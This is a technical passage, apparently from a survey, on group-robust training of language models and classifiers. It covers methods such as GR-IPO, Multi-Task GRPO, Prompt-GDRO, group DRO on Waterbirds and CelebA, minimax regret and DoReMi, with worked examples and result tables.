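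The model first learned to produce each country's most popular option. It was then trained on preference pairs that ranked that option above another chosen at random. Over five seeds, GR-IPO gave the worst group a lower test loss and a higher accuracy (the share of pairs the trained model orders correctly) than ordinary IPO. It also narrowed the range of losses across groups.

The adversary raised the weights of groups 2 and 5 and lowered those of the other three. Groups 2 and 5 had the lowest accuracy before preference training began. Ramesh and colleagues conclude that those groups' preferences are harder for the underlying model to predict.

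If the groups are numbered in the order the countries are listed, groups 2 and 5 are Egypt and Japan, which supply 22 and 28 percent of the examples. Equal weights would give each country 20 percent, so importance sampling would have moved weight away from the two worst-served groups. The experiment can't confirm this, because it compares GR-IPO only with ordinary IPO.

The preference pairs also omit the share of people who chose each answer, so an option chosen by 51 percent of a country wins its comparisons just as one chosen by 95 percent does. The test therefore measures how well the model identifies a country's most popular answer. Ramesh and colleagues' stated goal was to match the full distribution of opinion in each country, which is harder.

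GR-IPO ran at full strength (χ = 1), and the preprint tests no intermediate value of χ.

### Why the GRPO loss misleads the adversary

*Multi-Task GRPO* treats each reasoning task as a group. Ramesh and colleagues found that giving the adversary each task's GRPO loss, as GR-DPO does with each group's DPO loss, doesn't work.

GRPO scores each answer relative to the other answers to the same prompt. Suppose the model writes eight answers, of which two are correct and earn a reward of 1 and six are wrong and earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each correct answer a score, or advantage, of 1.73 and each wrong answer −0.58. If all eight answers are wrong, or all eight are correct, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. A task that the model always fails therefore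 gives the adversary the same signal as one that it always solves.

The problem also affects prompts with mixed results. The GRPO objective multiplies each answer's advantage by a ratio, which measures how much more likely the answer has become since the model wrote it, and then averages the products. The advantages in a batch always sum to zero, and every ratio is 1 before the model changes, so the objective starts at zero whatever the success rate, apart from a possible penalty for moving away from the reference model. Later values reflect how far the model has shifted towards its better answers, not how good those answers are.

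Ramesh and colleagues therefore update the policy with the GRPO loss but give the adversary the tasks' actual rewards.

### How the weights collapsed onto one task

The first version of their algorithm has no limit on the adversary. Write R_k for the average reward on task k. The adversary stores a number ξ_k for each task and sets the group weights to

α_k = exp(ξ_k) / Σ_j exp(ξ_j).

It then moves ξ downhill on the weighted reward. If R̄ = Σ_j α_j R_j is the weighted reward, the update is

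new ξ_k = ξ_k − η_α α_k (R_k − R̄).

Tasks with below-average rewards gain weight. Multiplicative weights would also subtract a multiple of the reward from ξ_k, but without the factor α_k. This factor makes it hard for the adversary to shift weight away from a task that already has most of it.

Suppose one task has a weight of 0.98 and a reward of 0.6, while two others each have a weight of 0.01 and a reward of 0.3. The adversary should shift weight to the other two. The gap in ξ would close by 0.3η_α per step under multiplicative weights, but it closes by only 0.009η_α under this update, about 34 times more slowly. Ramesh and colleagues applied the updates with AdamW, which enlarges persistently small steps and should reduce the slowdown.

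In one experiment, a model was trained on three tasks in this way. The weight on the worst task quickly rose towards 1 and stayed there until another task became worse, when the weight jumped to that task. One of the three tasks received almost no weight after the early steps. These jumps resemble the cycling that theory predicts for an adversary that reacts too strongly. At the end of the run, accuracy was low both on the worst task and on average.

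### Rewarding tasks for recent improvement

Ramesh and colleagues respond by basing the adversary's weights partly on how fast each task is improving. A task with low rewards may need no extra weight if it is already improving quickly, while another with the same rewards may have stalled.

They derive the new rule from a small game played at each step. Let J_k be the GRPO objective on task k and ∇J_k its gradient. The policy chooses a direction d in which to move its parameters, and the adversary chooses α. The payoff, which the policy maximises and the adversary minimises, is

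Σ_k α_k (∇J_k · d) − ½‖d‖² + λ Σ_k α_k R_k.

The first term is the weighted rate of improvement, the second keeps the step small, and the third is the weighted reward multiplied by a parameter λ. For fixed weights, the policy's best direction is d = Σ_k α_k ∇J_k, which is the ordinary weighted gradient. Substituting it leaves the adversary to minimise

½‖Σ_k α_k ∇J_k‖² + λ Σ_k α_k R_k.

The slope of this expression in α_k is ∇J_k · d + λR_k, the rate at which task k is improving plus λ times its reward. Calculating a separate gradient for every task would take a lot of compute, so the algorithm instead measures I_k, the change in task k's GRPO objective over the latest step, and uses I_k + λR_k in place of R_k in the adversary's update. The GRPO objective is better suited for this because it reflects changes in the model.

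For example, suppose tasks A and B both have a reward of 0.3, but A has just improved by 0.05 and B hasn't improved. Task C has a reward of 0.9 and has improved by 0.02. With λ = 0.2, the scores are 0.11 for A, 0.06 for B and 0.20 for C. The adversary favours the lowest score, so B gains the most relative to its current weight. With λ = 0, the scores are 0.05 for A, 0 for B and 0.02 for C. The adversary then favours C over A, even though the model is much better at C.

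A large λ recovers the adversary that uses only rewards, while a small λ pushes the tasks to improve at similar rates, regardless of their current performance.

### Assigned weights and realised weights

Even sensible weights may not determine what the model learns. If all the answers to a prompt get the same reward, their advantages are zero and the prompt contributes no gradient. The proportion of such prompts differs between tasks.

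Suppose two tasks have equal weight, but 20 percent of the prompts in one and 80 percent in the other give no gradient. The remaining prompts then split 80 to 20 in favour of the first task. The policy trains on that split instead of the equal weights the adversary chose, so the two players are no longer optimizing the same objective in opposite directions.

In the three-task experiment, the adversary alone gave one task an average weight of about 0.80, but that task made up only about 0.45 of the useful prompts. Ramesh and colleagues correct this with a ratio-preserving sampler:

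1. Draw a target number of prompts for each task according to the adversary's weights.
2. Generate answers for three times as many prompts as the batch needs. Draw extra prompts from tasks that have recently produced many without a gradient, up to a factor of five before renormalising.
3. Discard the prompts without a gradient.
4. If a task is still below its target, draw more prompts, mainly from the tasks with the largest shortfalls. Stop after ten rounds in the three-task experiment, or two in a larger one.
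5. Keep each task's target number and fill any remaining places with other useful prompts.

Another version tested discards and replaces prompts without enforcing the targets. In that version, the affected task had an average assigned weight of 0.63 but supplied only 0.36 of the useful batch. With the targets enforced, both figures were 0.43, and accuracy on the task rose from 62.4 to 64.8 percent. Without the targets, the adversary kept raising the task's weight while the model was still doing badly on it, but not by enough to make up for the missing prompts.

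### How much the adversary added

This experiment used Qwen-2.5-3B, an open model with about 3 billion parameters, on three tasks. In Countdown, the model combines a few numbers to reach a target; in Zebra, it solves logic puzzles; and in ARC, it infers a rule from three examples. ARC was the task with the large gap between assigned and realised weight.

The main comparison is with DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO. DAPO discards prompts that produce no gradient and samples tasks with equal probability. The table shows the effect of the adversary separately from the effect of how zero-gradient prompts are handled.

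| Method | Adversary | Prompts without a gradient | Worst-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | None | Kept | 30.3% |
| GRPO with reweighting | λ = 0.25 | Kept | 41.9% |
| DAPO | None | Replaced | 52.6% |
| Ratio-preserving sampler alone | None | Replaced, with equal task shares | 54.6% |
| Multi-Task GRPO | λ = 0.25 | Replaced, following the adversary's weights | 58.8% |

The full method beats GRPO by 28.5 points on the worst task. The sampler with fixed, equal weights accounts for 24.3 of those points, and the adversary adds the other 4.2. Most of the gain therefore comes from making sure every task supplies useful prompts.

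Adding the adversary to GRPO without the sampler had a larger effect, 11.6 points, but reduced average accuracy from 52.0 to 43.9 percent. The adversary lowered average accuracy when many of the prompts it selected gave no gradient. The sampler alone improved both measures, with an average of 68.9 percent compared with 65.2 percent for DAPO.

The last 4.2 points, which are the adversary's contribution, are uncertain. Each task has 200 test problems, so if the model answers each problem once, an accuracy near 55 percent has a standard error of about 3.5 points. Ramesh and colleagues also give two figures for GRPO's worst task at what appears to be the same stage of training, 30.3 percent in this comparison and 34.5 percent in an analysis of running time, which also differ by 4.2 points.

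The full method still outperforms DAPO when the two are compared by running time. Each step takes about 10 percent longer, because the sampler has to generate more answers. But with λ = 0.2, the full method reached 50 percent accuracy on the worst task after 38.6 hours, while DAPO took 98.0 hours. After 80 hours, worst-task accuracy was 53.6 percent with the full method and 43.2 percent with DAPO. This comparison doesn't separate the adversary's effect from the sampler's either.

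### Nine tasks and larger models

A second experiment split each task into easy, medium and hard versions, giving nine groups. With λ = 1.2, Multi-Task GRPO reached 46.3 percent on the worst task, the hard Zebra puzzles, about 6 points above DAPO and 16 above GRPO. Training on the three families of tasks one after another reached at most 41.1 percent. The model lost accuracy on earlier families as it learned later ones, and the result depended on the order of the families.

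Ramesh and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B on a more varied mixture of competition mathematics, ARC, and chemistry and physics questions.

| Method | Worst-task accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 15.0% |
| DAPO | 25.0% |
| Multi-Task GRPO, λ = 0.05 | 33.1% |
| Multi-Task GRPO, λ = 0.2 | 37.6% |

The worst task was ARC, which had many prompts without a gradient in the three-task experiment. Some of the lead over DAPO may therefore come from the sampler, but no run at this size tested the sampler alone. The runs with the two values of λ used the same sampler, so the 4.5-point difference between them is better evidence about the adversary. It suggests that greater emphasis on low rewards helps the worst task.

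In another test, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct learned to answer questions in biology, chemistry, physics and materials science. The full Multi-Task GRPO method reached 45.8 percent accuracy on the worst subject, more than any alternative. This comparison uses each method's highest worst-subject accuracy during training. Accuracy later fell for several alternatives, but not for Multi-Task GRPO.

### What these results imply about χ

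In the nine-task experiment, raising λ from 0.1 to 1.2 improved performance on the worst task and lowered average accuracy. Increasing χ in the objective J_χ would produce the same pattern, at least at a global optimum. But λ is a different parameter, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about χ.

At χ = 0 the adversary has no influence, but at λ = 0 it still moves weight towards tasks that have stopped improving. Unlike χ, which guarantees each task a minimum weight when every mixing weight is positive, λ guarantees no minimum.

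Ramesh and colleagues describe λ as an analogue of ε, the parameter of the ℓ1 penalty in their stated objective. The two work in opposite directions, because worst-task training corresponds to a large λ but a small ε.

An appendix to *Multi-Task GRPO* comes closer to testing χ. The method there sets the weights using only the rewards, but also shrinks every ξ_k towards zero at each step. When all the ξ_k are zero, the tasks have equal weights, so stronger shrinkage limits the adversary in much the same way as a smaller χ with equal mixing weights.

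With three tasks, very weak shrinkage (a coefficient of 0.00001) allowed the collapse described above. A coefficient of 0.01 prevented it and matched the improvement-based rule on the worst task. It also gave higher average accuracy than that rule, mostly because of Countdown, the easiest task, but the improvement-based rule did better on ARC.

With nine tasks, a coefficient of 0.0005 gave higher worst-task accuracy than the baselines, but not higher than the improvement-based rule with λ = 0.9 or 1.2. A coefficient of 0.01 had worked well for three tasks, but with nine, worst-task accuracy fell below DAPO's. Average accuracy rose but also stayed below DAPO's. A limit on the adversary can therefore be too weak or too strong, and a setting that suits one set of tasks may not suit another. The same may be true of χ, but these coefficients don't indicate a suitable value for it.

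### Prompt-GDRO and groups that change

Prompt-GDRO, which Panaganti and colleagues introduced in January 2026, sorts mathematics problems into ten bins by the model's recent success rate on each. A problem changes bins only when this rate crosses a boundary by a set margin, so small random changes don't move it back and forth.

If the adversary used total loss, it could favour a bin because it contains many problems. A hundred problems with a loss of 0.1 each have a total loss of 10, while five problems with a loss of 0.8 each have a total of 4. Prompt-GDRO avoids this bias by using the mean loss in each bin, which is higher for the five hard problems. It keeps a moving average S_b of this mean for each bin b and weights the bin in proportion to exp(0.65 S_b). The implementation also adjusts for each bin's share of the batch, so that rare bins are not at a disadvantage.

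The moving average also limits the adversary. Under plain multiplicative weights, a small but lasting difference in score between two bins would eventually move almost all the weight to one of them. With the moving average, a lasting difference of 1 makes one bin's weight only about 1.9 times the other's. If the reference weights are equal, the bin weights follow the same formula as under the KL penalty with a temperature of 1/0.65, about 1.5.

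Panaganti and colleagues checked the effect on the worst group in what they call a toy study on MATH, a set of competition problems.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy | Groups with substantial weight |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 33.9% | No adversary |
| Adversary without the correction | 37.7% | About 12 |
| Prompt-GDRO | 39.6% | About 24 |

The uncorrected adversary improved the worst group by 3.8 points. The corrected version added another 1.9 and spread its weight over twice as many groups. This supports the idea that an adversary can help more when it doesn't concentrate on a few groups, although the study reports only one figure for each method. The groups must have been finer than the ten success-rate bins, because about 24 of them carried weight.

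The experiment doesn't test χ, although its method includes a formula that looks like a use of it. The formula mixes the adversary's weights (99 percent) with equal weights (1 percent), which corresponds to χ = 0.99. The policy doesn't train on this mixture, because the algorithm multiplies each problem's advantages by the exponential weight from before the mixing step, up to a maximum of 15.

The adversary may also fail to find the worst group. It uses the GRPO loss, which *Multi-Task GRPO* found unreliable for this purpose. Later in training, it put much of its weight on bins with success rates between 60 and 90 percent. An adversary that responded to failure would have put the most weight on the bin with the lowest success rate. One possible explanation is that problems on which every answer is wrong have zero advantages, so their GRPO loss is close to zero.

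Panaganti and colleagues describe the favoured bins as the frontier of what the model can currently learn. On this account, Prompt-GDRO acts partly as a curriculum, choosing problems that are useful at the model's current stage of training. That may be a good way to improve a model, but its goal is different from protecting the worst group.

In their main experiments, they trained Qwen3 models of three sizes and measured overall performance on several sets of mathematics and science questions. The table gives pass@8, the percentage of questions for which at least one of eight answers was correct. It also includes Rollout-GDRO, a separate method that does not change the weights but varies how many answers the model writes for problems in each bin, while keeping the average number fixed.

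| Parameters | GRPO | Prompt-GDRO | Rollout-GDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 50.7% | 55.7% | 56.1% |
| 4 billion | 56.3% | 63.7% | 62.3% |
| 8 billion | 62.0% | 67.6% | 67.8% |

Prompt-GDRO improves on GRPO by 4.9 to 7.4 points. These figures come from each run's best checkpoint, which tends to inflate them all somewhat. The comparison also doesn't include a method such as DAPO, which replaces prompts that give no gradient but has no adversary. In *Multi-Task GRPO*, replacing such prompts accounted for most of the improvement over GRPO. Rollout-GDRO achieves similar gains without changing the bins' weights, so the benefit may come largely from spending more effort on problems that still give a useful training signal.

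## When does the adversary fail to help, or do harm?

The adversary can only reweight the listed groups, and it does so using only their training losses. Those losses can leave it nothing to correct, or lead it to put more weight on the wrong group. A limit such as χ fixes only some of these problems.

### Networks that fit all their training data

In the running example, the groups conflict because a single parameter has to fit both. Suppose instead that the model has three parameters, group A's loss is θ₁², and group B's loss is (1 − θ₁ − θ₂ − θ₃)². Any model with θ₁ = 0 and θ₂ + θ₃ = 1 has zero loss on both groups. Such a model is optimal under every choice of weights, so the adversary has no influence on which one training eventually finds. Networks with far more parameters than training examples are often in this position.

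Sagawa and colleagues showed in 2019 how this affects the worst group, using the bird photographs, known as Waterbirds, and two larger datasets. CelebA contains pictures of celebrities, and the task is to tell blond hair from dark. Only 1,387 of its 162,770 training pictures show blond men. In MultiNLI, a model judges whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Contradictions often contain words such as "never", so a model can learn to treat negation as a sign of contradiction. Only 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples have a second sentence that contains a negation and follows from the first.

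The table gives test accuracy in the worst group.

| Dataset | Regularisation | Average training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds | Strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | Standard | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA | Strong penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | Standard | 65.7% | 66.4% |
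| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 66.0% | 77.7% |

With standard regularisation, both methods reached at least 99 percent training accuracy in every group. Sagawa and colleagues write that group DRO brought no improvement in this setting. This matches their results on CelebA and MultiNLI, but not on Waterbirds, where group DRO gained 17 points.

They then raised the penalty on large parameters from 0.0001 to 1 for Waterbirds and to 0.1 for CelebA. The networks could no longer fit every picture, so the training objective determined which errors remained. Average training did poorly on the rare groups, while group DRO kept worst-group training accuracy at 97.5 percent on Waterbirds and 93.4 percent on CelebA. A stronger penalty didn't help on MultiNLI, but stopping after 3 passes over the data instead of 20 did. With early stopping, group DRO lowered average test accuracy by at most about 3 points.

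These comparisons overstate group DRO's advantage, because strong regularisation made training on the average loss perform worse. Sagawa and colleagues also tuned each method separately and added a third method, which samples every group equally often.

| Dataset | Average training | Equal sampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
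| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Equal sampling, which uses no adversary, achieves more than 85 percent of the improvement on the two image datasets. On MultiNLI, equal sampling does slightly worse than average training, and the adversary makes a real difference.

### Why the weights stop mattering

The three-parameter example also shows why different weights can lead to exactly the same model. A gradient step on group A changes only θ₁, and a step on group B changes all three parameters by the same amount. If every parameter starts at zero, θ₂ and θ₃ therefore stay equal, and the only zero-loss model that training can reach is (0, 0.5, 0.5). The weights affect how fast training reaches that model.

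Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) generalise this argument in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*. ERM, or empirical risk minimisation, means average training. For a linear model with squared loss, every gradient step is a weighted sum of the input vectors. If those vectors are linearly independent, training can reach exactly one model that fits every example. Any reweighting scheme that drives the training loss to zero must reach that model, even if its weights change throughout training. The paper demonstrates this with six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. Average training, equal group weights and group DRO all converged to the same 784 parameters.

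Very wide neural networks behave almost like linear models in this respect. If the weights on the training examples settle at positive values, the predictions of the reweighted and ordinary networks converge as the width grows. A weak penalty on the parameters changes little, because if the training loss still falls below a small number ε, the predictions differ by at most an amount proportional to √ε, plus a term that vanishes as the width grows.

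No finite model can reduce the logistic loss to zero, so the parameters grow without limit. Under similar conditions, their direction approaches that of the max-margin classifier, which leaves the widest possible gap between the two classes and doesn't depend on the group weights. The DPO loss of a log-linear policy with a uniform reference has the same form. The logistic-loss result therefore applies to GR-DPO when the feature differences are linearly independent, Θ is unbounded, the learning rate is small and the group weights settle at positive values. The squared-loss result applies in the same way to GR-IPO trained by gradient steps.

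These theorems describe the end of very long training, but language model fine-tuning usually stops after a few passes over the data. Sagawa and colleagues' results show how much early stopping can help. Zhai and colleagues reply that two benchmark studies from 2021 found little benefit from such methods in real applications, even with early stopping. They suggest more data, a better starting model, or a different loss. One such loss gives small groups a wider margin, and another falls towards zero more slowly than the logistic loss, so the weights still influence the final direction.

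In a 2026 study of language models, Fodeh and colleagues found that stronger weight decay helped every group, while standard group DRO usually lowered the score. This is consistent with regularisation being important, but they did not test whether overfitting caused group DRO's poor results. In reinforcement learning, the adversary's weights likewise have no effect on prompts that produce no gradient.

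Changing χ can't fix this failure, because both parts of J_χ are zero when every group loss is zero. Lowering χ makes one of the theorems' conditions easier to meet, since positive mixing weights keep every effective weight above zero. A developer has to keep the model from fitting every training example, or stop training when the worst group's held-out loss is lowest.

### Losses that training cannot reduce

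A group can also have a high loss that no model could lower. Adding 0.5 to group B's loss in the running example makes the losses θ² and (1−θ)² + 0.5. Each group's best model stays the same, but worst-group training moves from θ = 0.5 to θ = 0.75, where the two losses now tie at 0.5625. Group A's loss rises from 0.25 to 0.5625, while the part of B's loss that depends on the model falls only from 0.25 to 0.0625.

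With mixing weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and χ = 0.25, θ stays at 0.4 when noise adds 0.5 to group B's loss. Group B already had the larger loss at θ = 0.4, so the addition doesn't change the adversary's best response. This protection depends on which group has the noise, as the table shows. The last two columns of the table leave out the added 0.5.

| Group with 0.5 added | χ | θ | Reducible loss of A | Reducible loss of B |
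|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| B | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 |
| A | 1 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.5625 |
| Neither | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| A | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.5625 |

If the noise is in the majority group A, the adversary stops protecting B once A's loss exceeds B's. Setting χ to 0.25 then gives the same model as χ = 1, and B does worse than it would without the noise. Limiting the adversary's weight gives it no information about which losses can be reduced.

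In preference data, disagreement between labellers creates loss that training cannot remove. The best possible DPO loss on a comparison is about 0.20 if 95 percent of a group prefer the same answer, but about 0.67 if only 60 percent do, which is close to the 0.693 of an untrained policy. An adversary would keep adding weight to the divided group even after the model had learned all it could about that group's views.

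### Measuring loss above a baseline

A natural remedy is to subtract a baseline b_g from each group's loss. The payoff becomes

Σ_g α_g (L_g(θ) − b_g).

The baselines don't depend on θ, so the payoff is still convex if the group losses are. In the noisy version of the example, baselines of 0 for A and 0.5 for B bring the solution back to θ = 0.5.

Each baseline is the lowest loss any model could achieve on that group. Agarwal and Zhang (2022) propose this choice in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*. They define a model's regret on a population as its loss minus the lowest loss any model in the family could achieve there, and they minimise the largest regret. This regret differs from the two players' regret during training.

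Using one baseline per group also bounds the regret on every mixture of the groups. On a mixture α, no model can have a loss below Σ_g α_g b_g. The regret on that mixture is therefore at most Σ_g α_g (L_g(θ) − b_g), which can't exceed the largest single-group regret.

Agarwal and Zhang illustrate the difference with two populations of numbers. In one, every number is 0.1. In the other, half are 0 and half are 1. The model must choose either 0.3 or 0.6 as its guess for both means, and the loss is the squared error.

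| Guess | Loss, all 0.1 | Loss, 0 or 1 | Largest loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Worst-group training chooses 0.6 to save 0.03 on the noisy population, at a cost of 0.21 on the other. Minimax regret chooses 0.3.

Minimax regret can also choose badly, as its proponents acknowledge. Suppose three models have losses of (0, 1), (0.5, 0.9) and (0.51, 0.4) on two groups. The lowest possible losses are 0 and 0.4, so the models' largest regrets are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.51. Minimax regret picks the second model. Worst-group training picks the third, which seems better because its loss is 0.5 lower on the second group and only 0.01 higher on the first. The first group's baseline of 0 comes from a model that does terribly on the second group, so no acceptable model can reach it.

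To use regret, the developer must also estimate the best achievable loss for every group. *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023) gives a method for random samples whose optimisation error shrinks roughly as √((ln K)/T), where T is the number of steps. But a model fitted to a small group may memorise its few examples, which makes the estimated best loss too low and the group's regret too high.

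### DoReMi and the choice of reference model

A cheaper option is to use one reference model to set every group's baseline. DoReMi does this to choose how much of each kind of text should go into a language model's pretraining data. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023) describe three steps in *DoReMi*:

1. Train a small reference model on the original mixture of domains, such as web pages, books and code.
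2. Train a proxy model of the same size against an adversary that raises the weight of domains where the proxy's loss exceeds the reference model's.
3. Average the adversary's weights over the whole run and train a much larger model on data mixed in those proportions.

The adversary's update also clips each token's excess loss at zero. If the proxy does worse than the reference by 0.2 on one token and better by 0.2 on another, the average excess is zero but the clipped average is 0.1. The proxy trains on the ordinary weighted loss, so the two players don't have exactly the same payoff.

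After each update, DoReMi smooths the weights by replacing α with (1−c)α + cu, where u gives all domains equal weight and c is 0.001. This is the formula for effective weights with equal mixing weights and χ = 0.999. With 22 domains, it guarantees each one a weight of only about 0.00005. The next update starts from the smoothed weights, so a domain's weight never has to recover from below that minimum.

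Using a single reference model as the baseline can leave a group no better off than average training does. In the original running example, average training gives θ = 0.2, with a loss of 0.04 for A and 0.64 for B. If these losses are the baselines, both groups have zero excess loss at θ = 0.2. Raising θ makes A's excess loss positive, and lowering it makes B's positive, so the robust solution is the reference model itself and B's loss stays at 0.64.

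This happens whenever the reference is a Pareto-efficient member of the family, because a model whose largest excess is below zero would beat the reference on every group. A model that minimizes a positively weighted average of the group losses is Pareto-efficient, so a fully trained reference would leave the adversary with no useful role. In practice, the proxy starts untrained and spends much of its run behind the finished reference, so DoReMi's average weights partly reflect how far each domain's loss still has to fall.

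For GR-DPO, subtracting the losses of the reference policy π_ref would achieve nothing, because its loss is log 2 on every pair.

DoReMi nevertheless worked well in its original test on The Pile, a collection of text from 22 domains. Proxy and reference models with 280 million parameters set the domain weights for a model with 8 billion. The large model had a lower loss in all 22 domains than one trained on the default mixture, and it reached that model's final accuracy on question-answering and similar tasks 2.6 times faster. Its worst-domain loss was 1.46, compared with 1.71 for the default mixture. Using the proxy's raw loss instead of the excess loss lowered average accuracy, as did using only the reference model's loss with its sign reversed to favour easy domains.

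The results for larger proxies were weaker. Training directly against the adversary harmed a 1-billion-parameter proxy, which had a worst-domain loss of 2.11, compared with 1.94 for an ordinary model of the same size, and did worse in every domain. The average weights from that run were still useful, because a new 1-billion-parameter model trained with them had a worst-domain loss of 1.92. Xie and colleagues suspect that multiplying losses by weights works less well than sampling data in those proportions. The large and small proxies also favoured different web collections, which suggests that the weights depend on the training run.

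Two later comparisons found simpler mixtures at least as good. In *Aioli*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 160 million parameters on six combinations of text sources. No existing method, including DoReMi, consistently had a lower average test loss than mixing the sources in equal proportions. They attribute the inconsistency to the methods' inaccurate assumptions about how the mixture affects the losses. DoReMi's update treats training on a domain as affecting only that domain's loss, although text from one source can also help with another.

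*Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility* (Held, Paranjape and colleagues, 2025) tested three versions of DoReMi, each with a different reference mixture, using models of up to 4.1 billion parameters. UniMax, a rule that spreads weight as evenly as possible while capping how often any source repeats, did better than all three, both when data were plentiful and when training had to repeat some of the data. UniMax needs only the sizes of the sources and no trial training runs.

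Both studies weaken the case for using an adversary to choose pretraining data, but they measured average performance, so they don't show whether DoReMi protects the worst domain. Researchers still use DoReMi as a baseline, as in *GEM* (2026).

### Small groups with unreliable losses

A low training loss is weaker evidence of good performance on new data for a small group than for a large one. When Sagawa and colleagues trained group DRO on Waterbirds with a strong penalty, accuracy in the smallest group was 15.4 points lower on test pictures than on training pictures. In the largest group, the difference was 1.0 point. The adversary sets its weights using only the training loss, so it may move weight away from the small group while that group still does badly on new data.

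Their remedy is to add an estimate of the gap to each training loss. The policy then minimises

max over g of [L_g(θ) + C/√N_g],

where N_g is the number of training examples in group g and C is a constant that the developer chooses. The square root comes from standard bounds on generalisation, in which the gap shrinks as 1/√N_g. With C = 2, the 56 pictures of waterbirds on land get an extra 0.27, while a group of 3,500 would get only 0.03. Unless the small group's training loss is already lower by the difference, the adversary treats it as worse off.

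On Waterbirds, the adjustment raised worst-group test accuracy from 84.6 to 90.5 percent and lowered average accuracy from 96.6 to 93.7 percent. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 86.7 to 87.8 percent and the average barely changed. Too large an adjustment does harm, as with C = 4 on Waterbirds, where performance improved on the small groups but worsened on the large ones.

The adjustment adds to a group's loss, whereas a baseline correction subtracts from it. In the running example, adding 0.5 to B's loss moves θ to 0.75 whether the 0.5 represents noise or an expected gap. The move is sensible if B's true loss is that much higher than its training loss, but it harms A for no good reason if the 0.5 is noise. A developer can combine the two corrections by giving the adversary L_g − b_g + C/√N_g, although errors in b_g are likely to be largest for small groups, which also get the largest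 adjustments.

The added term has no effect in average training, because a constant doesn't change the gradient. In J_χ it therefore belongs inside the maximum, and its influence disappears as χ goes to zero. It also can't replace regularisation. When all the training losses are near zero, the smallest group has the largest adjusted loss and gets all the weight, but the gradient of its loss is almost zero.

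Choosing C requires reliable held-out data, which small groups tend to lack. Sagawa and colleagues built their Waterbirds validation set with more balanced groups than the training set, and they warn that tuning on a skewed validation set would be noisier. C also has to match the scale of the loss, as does the adversary's step size.

### Missing and mislabelled groups

The adversary can raise the weight of a listed group only as a whole. If losses are never negative and a hidden subgroup makes up a share s of group g, the subgroup's average loss can be as high as L_g/s, where L_g is the average loss of the whole group. For example, if the group's average loss is 0.25, a tenth of its members could have an average loss of 2.5. Group-robust training gives no guarantee for a population that doesn't appear in the data.

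Wrong labels shrink the adversary's choices, much like mixing weights. Suppose that a fifth of the examples labelled B in the running example really belong to A. Even if the adversary puts all its weight on label B, the true group B gets a weight of only 0.8. The equilibrium requires a weight of 0.5, so worst-group training still finds θ = 0.5. If more than half of the examples labelled B belonged to A, the adversary could no longer give the true group B a weight of 0.5.

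Limiting the adversary leaves less room for such errors. With mixing weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and χ = 0.25, the label B has an effective weight of 0.4, of which only 0.32 falls on true members of B. The solution moves from θ = 0.4 to 0.32, and B's true loss rises from 0.36 to 0.46. These figures assume the wrong labels are random. If they fall mainly on A's noisiest examples, B's measured loss also rises for reasons unrelated to B.

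Sagawa and colleagues tested imperfect groups on CelebA. They replaced the gender label with a label for wearing lipstick and added four labels not directly related to the task, such as smiling and wearing eyeglasses. Combining these five labels with hair colour gave 64 groups. Accuracy in the worst of the four original groups was 78.9 percent, compared with 86.7 percent using the correct groups and 37.8 percent under average training. Lipstick is closely related to gender in these pictures, so the result shows that a good substitute can work. A label unrelated to the model's mistakes would offer much less protection.

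Listing more groups reduces the risk of missing one, but it makes each group smaller, so each group's loss is harder to estimate and training may need more steps. Xie and colleagues warn that with very fine domains, the adversary could put all its weight on a few extreme examples. Ghosal and Li (2023) instead account for uncertainty in the group labels by giving each example a probability of belonging to each group rather than a single label.

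### Uncertainty within each group

Even when the labels are correct, the members of a group may differ between training and use. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* therefore lets the adversary change the data inside each group as well as the group weights. The objective replaces L_g with the highest expected loss over all distributions within a set Wasserstein distance of group g's training data. This distance measures the least movement of probability needed to turn one distribution into the other, counting both how much is moved and how far.

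Searching over all such distributions is impractical for a neural network, so the algorithm uses a penalty. For each training example, it looks for a nearby point z that maximises

loss at z − γ × (cost of moving the example to z).

The method takes 100 gradient steps to find the moved examples z, then computes every group's loss on them. It updates the group weights by multiplicative weights and then updates the model. A larger γ keeps the moved examples closer to the originals.

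The experiment used census records of 47,621 people in six groups, defined by race and by whether income exceeds $50,000. The training data had equal numbers of people at each level of education, while the test data kept the natural proportions. The table gives averages over ten runs, and its first column shows the mean accuracy of the six groups.

| Method | Mean of six groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
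| Average training | 54.7% | 8.2% |
| Uncertainty about the data, no groups | 51.7% | 2.9% |
| Group DRO | 69.5% | 56.1% |
| Group DRO with uncertainty in each group | 71.5% | 61.3% |

Most of the improvement over average training comes from the group weights. Uncertainty within groups adds about 5 points to worst-group accuracy, but results varied by 4 to 6 points between runs. The advantage was larger when the researchers varied the mix of education levels in the test data, where worst-group accuracy stayed between 60 and 63 percent, compared with 40 to 45 percent for group DRO.

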